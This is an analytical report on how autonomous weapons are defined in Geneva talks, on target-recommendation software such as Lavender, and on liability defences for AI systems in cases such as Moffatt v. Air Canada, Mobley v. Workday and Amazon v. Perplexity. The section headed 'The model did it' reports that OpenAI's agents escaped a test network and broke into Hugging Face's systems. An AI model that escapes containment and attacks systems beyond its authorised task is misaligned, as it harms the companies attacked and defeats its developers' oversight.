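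The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same test in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version classes weapons as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and expressly includes those that an operator can override. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive, as annotated by Scharre (2023), also applies to these weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*.

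Three weapons and one kind of software show how much the definitions differ. Phalanx is a ship's gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. More than twenty countries have adopted it from the US Navy (Sari, 2026). The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, listens for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy systems and dives on a match. The American BAT was a small munition that a larger missile would release over a group of armoured vehicles. An operator would choose the group, and each munition would then find its own vehicle to attack (CNAS, 2021).

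| System | China, 2018 | Britain, 2011 | Red Cross | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| BAT | No | No | Probably | No, semi-autonomous |
| Software that recommends targets for a person to approve | No | No | No | No |

### Reasons and motives

Governments that prefer a narrow definition can cite the Phalanx gun. A missile may reach a ship before a sailor can approve each shot, and so far navies have used such guns mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. A ban on every weapon that selects and engages targets would leave crews less safe. However, a broad definition need not lead to a ban. The US directive defines autonomous weapons broadly but does not require the senior review for supervised systems that defend ships and bases. Many governments in the CCW likewise want to prohibit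 some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

Lawmakers may also fix the wrong boundary while the technology is still changing. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) argued for describing general characteristics of these weapons, because engineers were still making advances and governments' understanding was still improving. This is a good reason to avoid technical detail. It supports "select and engage" at least as well as it supports China's list, since a condition about machine learning ties a definition to one technique.

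Chinese delegates don't accept that their definition is narrow. They can point to a second Chinese paper, from 2022, which used the five characteristics to identify "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that states should ban, and left room for regulating "acceptable" ones that stay under human control. On this reading, the list defines which weapons to ban, not the full range of autonomous weapons. But a drone with an off-switch would still fall outside the ban, even if the switch were of little use.

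Critics suspect that China wanted credit for supporting a ban that would not affect its own weapons. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, noted that China's air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the same day in 2018 that China endorsed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. This shows that China had an interest in a narrow definition, but a government that sincerely feared only uncontrollable machines could also have endorsed the ban while pursuing drone swarms.

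Other countries' positions also make it hard to infer a motive from a definition. The United States has a broad definition and opposes binding international rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons had big advantages, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, China welcomed an expert report whose definition did not require a weapon to be unstoppable or to evolve. China was evidently willing to accept a broader definition in a non-binding text. Its willingness or refusal to accept one in a treaty would be much better evidence of its motives.

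### Three verbs in Geneva

The *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in Geneva, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its 18 December 2025 version defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This is close to the American and Red Cross wording but adds the verb "identify".

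The extra verb matters because a weapon must perform all three functions to meet the definition. If a person does the identifying, a government could argue that the weapon falls outside it. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari argues for dropping it again and treating identification as part of selection. He points out that people always do some of the identifying. Even with a Harpy, they decide in advance which radar signals count as hostile. Unless "select" is read broadly, a nominal human contribution to one function could take a weapon outside the definition.

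The December draft addressed part of this problem in a separate clause, under which a weapon is still autonomous even if a human operator sets its target parameters. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the chair added the clause to prevent a narrower reading. An officer who tells a drone to attack any vehicle shaped like a rocket launcher has set a parameter, but the drone still determines which object on the ground fits.

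### "Lethal" and a "specific group of targets"

Governments also argued about the word "lethal". The December draft kept it but added that a weapon can still qualify even if someone can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence because lethality was part of the group's mandate. Panama objected that the law of armed conflict protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. As a compromise, New Zealand proposed that if the group added the phrase, it should also record that "lethal" refers to what a weapon can do, whatever happens in a particular attack. These exchanges are in a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

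A harder dispute concerned weapons like the BAT. By the last session, a second sentence in the clause on target parameters excluded attacks on a group of targets that people had chosen. Ireland called this a loophole because an operator's knowledge of the targets goes out of date. For example, an officer might see six armoured vehicles in a wood and fire a missile that takes 40 minutes to arrive. By then, two may have left and an ambulance may have parked beside the others. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack, and several governments supported this.

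The chair had suggested "specific group of targets", but Bangladesh, Panama and the Red Cross preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that under the chair's wording a weapon might select its own targets within the group, whereas the alternative would mean that a person had chosen each one.

The chair kept his word order but explained the phrase on the record shortly before the report was adopted. According to a transcript on the United Nations website, he said it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon finds the objects that belong to it, the weapon is still autonomous.

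A recent attack shows how hard this line could be to apply. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India cites a *New York Times* investigation that found operators had directed the drone to the station and its software had then selected a target, probably the propane tanks. If the operators had decided to hit the tanks at that station, Russia could say that they chose a specific group of targets, but if they had told the drone to look for fuel tanks in general, they chose a category. The investigators recovered the drone's computer and some of its software, but it may not be possible to tell from wreckage what the operators had decided.

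The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Under J3016, by contrast, Tesla's stated intention largely determines the level of its software. A manufacturer could not exempt a weapon from the Geneva definition by describing it as a surveillance drone, or by saying that soldiers will normally choose the targets. The test may be too broad, because it covers a drone that can select its own targets even if an army always uses it under manual control.

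### The September report

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

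| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of" doing so, whatever its design purpose |
| Targets set by people | Setting parameters does not exclude a weapon | Choosing a set of potential targets does not exclude it; choosing a "specific group of targets" does |
| Use without killing | Does not exclude it | Does not exclude it |
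| Future changes | Possible, including exclusions | Still possible |
| Making, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if no lawful use is possible | No such paragraph |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Ethical considerations | "due regard" | No reference |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | No reference; a June 2026 draft required them | No reference |

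The definition changed less than the duties attached to it. Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. IANS, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. But the chair had already removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons the day before. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken states' existing obligations.

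According to the *Post*, the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Depending on its wording, that requirement could have come close to a ban, because a weapon that needs human review of each target does not select and engage targets without human intervention. Sari had raised a similar problem with the June draft, which called for the "assessment of legal obligations by a human". If this meant that a person had to make every legal judgement about every target, he argued, nobody could lawfully use any weapon that met the definition. He preferred to read it as requiring a person to be accountable for the assessment.

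The final report still makes human judgement and control a condition of complying with the law. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read this as a new legal standard or as requiring constant direct control. Governments could thus agree on a fairly broad definition partly because they had not agreed on what it would require of them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, thought governments had weakened even the definition. In Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, its director said that governments had substantially diluted three years of work in the last hours.

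### Two years to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which is held every five years. Before the conference began, campaigners had asked for one year to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states had said they supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, which made them a majority of its members, but the consensus rule meant that a majority was not enough.

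The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

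Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed to a resolution of October 2026 in which 163 states had called for negotiations (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The wording of the definition will probably become more contentious if the instrument looks likely to be binding, because each exclusion would then exempt particular weapons from legal duties. The September report leaves room to reopen the definition.

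### Software that recommends targets

None of these definitions covers software that only recommends whom or what to attack. Conn (2025) warns that governments may overlook such software because it doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. Some of it is already used on a large scale. According to IANS, the *Washington Post* reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

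The most detailed public account of such a system is an April 2024 report in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* on Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. The magazine's sources said that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

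The account relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been directly involved. The *Guardian* published the same allegations, but *+972* had shared the testimony with it, so the *Guardian* report is not independent confirmation. The officers described practices in the first weeks of the war, and outsiders have no access to the army's records.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

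The two accounts differ on how carefully people checked the targets, but in both a person approved each one, so Lavender falls outside the Geneva definition whichever account is right. A weapon is outside the definition if a person intervenes, and the definition does not specify how much time or information that person must have. Nominal approval can therefore be enough to exclude a weapon, much as it can keep a lender outside the rules on automated decisions.

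A strike can be unlawful even if the system used falls outside the definition. Sari explains that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. That duty applies to the particular person or object under attack. If the *+972* account is accurate, a 20-second check of the target's sex would be very hard to reconcile with that duty, however accurate the software is overall.

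Defenders of the Geneva definition can reply that the CCW deals with weapons, and that covering every program that informs an attack would bring in maps, databases and weather forecasts. This is a good reason to keep such software out of a ban on autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to have no rules for it. For instance, the December draft's instruction to states to reduce automation bias applied only to autonomous weapons. An analyst approving a list of names is at least as exposed to that bias as someone who launches a Harpy.

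Before the conference, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked in AFP's *‘A moral red line’?* what supervision would ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than rubber-stamp a recommendation. An investigator could start by checking how long analysts spent on each name, how many names they rejected and what evidence they saw. Armies hold those records and have no reason under the Geneva definition to disclose them.

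## Two defences against liability: the AI acted alone, or it was only a tool

A company sued over its software can call the software a mere tool, much as the Israeli army did, which puts the responsibility on the customer who used it. It can also claim that the software acted by itself and nobody at the company did anything wrong. The two descriptions contradict each other, but the company could owe nothing if a court accepted either one.

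### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

Air Canada's dispute with Jake Moffatt is the usual example of the claim that the software acted by itself, although the airline may never have put it that way. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and he went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. Air Canada offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and its chatbot told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if he had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. The airline refused, though one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

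He took the airline to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats his complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which he had to show that:

- the airline owed him a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- he reasonably relied on it;
- his reliance caused him a loss.

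The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that all five elements were met. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt said he would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, and Rivers believed him. None of the five elements concerns how a chatbot works. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear from the decision whether it was a language model or a set of scripted replies.

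Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare. Rivers put that fare at $380 each way before taxes and charges, because an employee had quoted it to Moffatt by telephone and the airline offered no other figure. (Two slips in the decision's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

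### "In effect"

Rivers noted that Air Canada gave no reason for denying liability for its "agents, servants, or representatives", a group in which it included the chatbot. He then wrote, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". The phrase "In effect" shows that he was describing what he took the argument to imply.

Many reports, including a BBC article, presented the phrase as the airline's own. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, reproduced the BBC's passage, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) repeated it before the full Senate voted. The legal news service Law360 had kept "In effect" in its report on the decision, and so did an analysis for the California Assembly.

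The distinction matters because the argument Rivers recorded doesn't depend on the chatbot's autonomy. It puts the chatbot in the same class as human representatives, whose mistakes at work a company is usually liable for. If the argument were right, Air Canada would also escape liability when an employee gave a customer the wrong rule by telephone. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, so he did not have to decide whether software can be anyone's agent.

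### California bars the autonomy defence

California has since barred defendants from using the argument that most people thought Air Canada had made. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU's AI Act and likewise sets no minimum level of autonomy. An AI program therefore doesn't have to be an agent for the ban to apply. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the ban to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models.

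The ban on arguing that the AI acted alone applies to everyone in the supply chain. Suppose a clinic buys a diagnostic program that it cannot inspect, and the program misses a tumour. The clinic can't tell the patient that the program acted alone, but it can say that the developer sold it a defective product. Because companies can still blame each other, Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises them to check who pays under their contracts.

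The bill's supporters worried that victims would have nobody to sue. In a letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), they pointed out that AI has no bank account or liability insurance, and that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog. They also did not want to wait for the courts to decide who was liable. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, said courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner shop.

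TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, feared that the bill would impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. In its view, defendants would lose their arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Another industry group, Chamber of Progress, objected that the bill limited what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later accepted the bill's aim but warned that a court might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

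Amendments in September 2025 addressed much of this. They preserved every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. A week later the Assembly approved the final text 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The legislature's staff doubted that the ban was necessary. The Assembly's privacy committee called the defence theoretical, saw no sign that anyone had used it in California and thought it unlikely to succeed. The final Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), adds that companies sued over AI had instead invoked free speech or the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content, or had argued that the plaintiff had failed to prove part of the claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence. Its only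 example of an attempt was Air Canada, and the evidence for that was a misquoted summary.

Banning the defence before anyone has used it can still be worthwhile, because the first injured person won't have to pay to defeat it. But such a ban would change the outcome of few cases. The Senate's appropriations committee nevertheless warned that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits, at a cost of about $10,500 per court day.

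### What defendants can still argue

The final Assembly analysis applies the law to a hypothetical company, XYZ, that sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping recommended safety checks and without properly testing how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. She can win her case by proving that XYZ owed her a duty of care, that its poor testing breached that duty, and that the breach caused her injuries.

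Without AB 316, XYZ might have argued that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the link between XYZ's poor testing and the accident. The new section rules out that argument. XYZ may still argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, and a court that agrees could reduce what XYZ owes.

Suppose XYZ ran every recommended test and the car accelerated anyway, for a reason no engineer had thought of. The company may not claim that the AI acted autonomously, but it may bring evidence that nobody could have foreseen the accident. These could be almost the same argument. The analysis is inconsistent here, because it describes the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill seeks to rule out, while noting that evidence on foreseeability remains available. The section's wording favours the defendant on this point, so a careful developer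 can probably still win, and TechNet's fear of strict liability looks exaggerated. The dispute would be about what XYZ tested and knew, as it should be in a negligence case.

No published ruling appears to have applied the section yet. Twelve lawsuits against OpenAI could eventually produce one. A San Francisco court coordinated them in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. But the central question is whether ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product, and OpenAI can contest that without claiming that its chatbot acted alone.

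### Workday and the employers' criteria

AB 316 does not bar the opposite defence. A company can still argue that its software is only a tool and that its customer made the decision, because the law expressly allows a defendant to blame another party.

*Mobley v. Workday* is an important test of that defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its recruitment software, which many employers use, had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it gave very little detail about his applications or Workday's part in them (Law and the Workplace, 2024), but she let him file an amended one.

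Workday then argued that it simply provided a tool that implemented the employers' criteria, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). In this version of the tool argument, the employer judges each answer.

On 12 July 2024, Lin allowed the case to continue. She rejected Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited anyone. But federal discrimination laws also count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. As the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains, Lin also followed an earlier appeal decision that an agent can itself be liable if an employer has delegated to it functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did both, and did not just apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way". He received one rejection at 1:50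 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, Law and the Workplace reports. If an employer used one to sort applicants by age and delete everyone over 50, the company that makes the spreadsheet would not be the employer's agent, because it takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same would be true of the company that makes the email program used to send the rejections.

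She also worried about a gap in the law. A vendor might design its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers who use it. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the vendor were neither an employer nor an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had discriminated on purpose.

The agent in this ruling is Workday, the company. Lin classified the company by what its program allegedly did, which makes her test function-based. She did not decide that a program can be a legal agent. Being an agent widened Workday's liability, whereas Air Canada had mentioned its "agents" to try to avoid liability. The word "tool" has also served different purposes. Workday used it to place responsibility on its customers, while the Assembly's privacy committee called AI systems "tools used by human beings"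 to explain why people must answer for the harm these systems do.

A fast rejection email in the middle of the night is weak evidence against Workday, because it shows that no person was involved but not who chose the criteria. Seyfarth, which advises employers, notes that an employer's own minimum requirement could produce the same email. If a hospital tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the hospital has made the decision and the software only applies it. If the software instead scores licensed nurses by how closely they resemble past recruits and rejects the lower half, the hospital has left much of the judgement to Workday's product. No person approves the rejections in either case, so a rule based on human approval would treat the two alike, although the software fits Lin's description of an agent only in the second.

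### The case in 2026

On 16 May 2025, Lin gave preliminary permission for other applicants to join Mobley's age discrimination claim, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). The main issue was whether Workday's system put applicants over 40 at a disadvantage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought common evidence could settle this, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. In New York City, by contrast, the weight an employer gives a score can determine whether the hiring law covers the software.

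In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that are neutral in form but disadvantage older people. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The dispute over who decides also affects which law applies. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment law, including claims by people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs had alleged that the scoring and rejection decisions came from systems Workday designed and operated at its California headquarters. If the employers made every decision and the software only helped, that connection to California would be much weaker.

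Workday still describes its product as a tool. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that its recruitment software does not "make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control of hiring. The company also says the software considers only qualifications. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday was the employers' agent. Lin's 2024 ruling accepted only that Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough.

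Workday's internal records could settle much of this. They should show who set the rules behind each rejection, how many applicants no person ever reviewed, and how often employers reversed a recommendation. If they show that Workday's software rejected people using criteria no employer had chosen, the company could hardly use the autonomy defence, which AB 316 would probably rule out, at least for the claims under California law.

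### "The model did it"

When a developer's AI agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer has to choose between similar descriptions of the incident, such as the following.

| The developer says... | Who is responsible, on that account | Could it argue this in a Californian court? |
|---|---|---|
| The model did it by itself | Nobody | No |
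| Nobody could have foreseen it | Nobody, if the developer took reasonable care | Yes |
| A contractor set up the test wrongly | The contractor, at least in part | Yes |
| A customer gave the model the task | The customer, at least in part | Yes |

"The model did it" can be an accurate description of events, but it doesn't establish who is responsible. Other laboratories need to know, step by step, what a model did, and AB 316 doesn't prevent such accounts because it restricts only what a defendant may argue in a lawsuit. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a paper that separates cause from responsibility. In it, Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, argue that the law can attribute a system's conduct to the people who built or deployed it without giving the system legal personality. Courts already attribute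 intentions to companies, which have no minds.

Blaming a contractor is better for the victim than blaming the model, because a contractor can pay compensation. If a contractor left a supposedly closed network connected to the internet, that is a real fault and the developer is right to report it. But the open connection explains only how the model could get out, not why it then attacked somebody. The developer also chose the contractor, decided what to test and could have checked the connection before the test began. Blaming only the misconfiguration treats the model as a passive object, when its behaviour is part of what went wrong.

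The claim that nobody could have foreseen a break-in was probably strongest before the first one became public. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see unexpected conduct by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI replied to the California attorney general's lawsuit that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. That reply would weaken an argument that the Hugging Face attack was unforeseeable, especially if the laboratories knew of the problem beforehand. It is less clear whether AB 316 applies to that lawsuit, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the state, not Hugging Face.

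At the end of September 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Criminal liability would make intention more important, since many crimes require it. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

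- how far the system went beyond what a person had directed;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- where it was in use, and whether vulnerable people were involved.

No court has adopted this list as a test. If one did, the first two factors would presumably make the autonomy defence harmful to the developer that used it, because stressing how far and how persistently its agent had strayed from its instructions would help the other side show that the conduct was intentional.

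## Existing law and proposals for a separate legal category

Gervais and Nay propose attributing an AI system's conduct to people without giving the system legal personality. Existing law mostly does this already, although the person held responsible isn't always the one who could best have prevented the harm. Suppose the owner of a café in Ohio asks an AI shopping agent to order 40 bags of coffee at $20 each. The agent orders 4,000, and the seller wants $80,000. The harm is purely financial, but the debt could close the café.

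### Who owes the $80,000

The seller has the easiest claim. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start or answer a transaction without human review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. The drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so it is not a legal agent despite its name. Even though nobody at the café decided to make the purchase, the owner therefore probably owes the seller the money.

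A buyer whose software orders a hundred times the usual amount can try to escape the contract on the ground of mistake. American law may allow this if the seller had reason to know of the error, and the size of the order is good evidence that the seller did. But the seller may have used software too, and then it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed. Under that test, a seller whose programmer never thought about absurd orders would not count as knowing of the mistake.

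The Act also lets an individual undo her own mistake, such as typing two extra zeros, if the seller's software gave her no chance to correct it, but it has no similar rule for a mistake by her own software. How much she owes depends on whether the seller can resell the goods. If she refuses delivery and the seller resells the coffee at $17 a bag, she owes the $3 difference on each bag, or $12,000, plus costs. If the goods were cups printed with the café's name, the seller could resell almost none of them, and she could owe nearly the full price.

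Agency law might treat the café owner better. If an employee had placed the order, the café would owe the money only if the employee had authority to place it, or if the café's conduct had led the seller to reasonably believe so. Few sellers could reasonably believe that a new barista may spend $80,000. If the café did have to pay, it could in theory recover the money from the employee. Treating the program as an instrument removes both protections. Sellers can reply that they never see a café's private instructions, and that the café chose the software and could have set a spending limit. Even under agency law, the owner would have to prove that she asked for 40 bags, and the record of her request may be on the developer's servers.

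### Suing the company that made the agent

The café owner has to show that the developer should bear the loss. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss from a defective product and leave such losses to the contract between the parties. The developer usually wrote that contract and may have limited its liability to the subscription fee.

If a court did hear a negligence claim, the claimant would need to prove that careless design caused the order. The same request may produce an order for 40 bags the next time it is run, because a language model's output varies. The fault may also lie with a misleading product page or another company's software. Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that businesses usually run several narrow agents together, since each is cheaper to build and test. One agent may have read the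 request correctly and passed it to another that misread it.

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but it mostly covers other kinds of harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would greatly help claimants when nobody outside the company can inspect the agent.

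A café owner in Lyon still could not use the directive to recover the price of the coffee. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for a bad bargain, and it excludes property and data that people use only for work. If the agent erased her family photographs while placing the order, she could claim for the photographs but not for the €80,000. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Private shoppers have a simpler remedy, because EU consumer law usually lets them cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but that right does not extend to businesses.

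So the café owner will probably pay, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake. That gives her a reason to set a spending limit. The developer has much less reason to build one in, though it could do so once for all its customers. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation a task needs would depend on its operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under the traffic light system, an order for 40 bags might go through automatically, while one for 4,000 would wait for the owner's approval. This would prevent the loss without changing who is liable or deciding whether software can be a legal agent.

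### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon did not want the assistant's orders, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The main question was whether the assistant enters Amazon's site as the customer, who has an account, or as a third party that needs Amazon's permission.

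On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney treated Perplexity as a third party and barred it from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook users had let another company send messages through their accounts. That company was liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a customer can share her password with an agent but cannot consent on Amazon's behalf.

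The federal appeals court for the western states reversed the order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith began with the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" refers to a person or company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court then had to decide who was using the tool to access Amazon's computers.

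Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots of pages in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address. Amazon objected that Safari does not choose its own actions, and that Perplexity's servers were directing the assistant. The court held that sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers, so the user was the one who had access.

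The court also noted that the law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts resolve ambiguities in such statutes in favour of the defendant. If Perplexity was hacking, customers who had asked it to shop might be its accomplices. This is a persuasive reason to keep shopping agents out of a law on hacking, but it has little bearing on who should pay when they make mistakes. Smith expressly left open liability in tort, and whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant closely enough to be the one accessing Amazon. The same task could lead to a different ruling if the agent browsed from its developer's servers, because it would then contact Amazon directly.

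An industry association complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court nevertheless left its decision in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. A post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), describes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In his own comments below the post, Goldman adds that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online.

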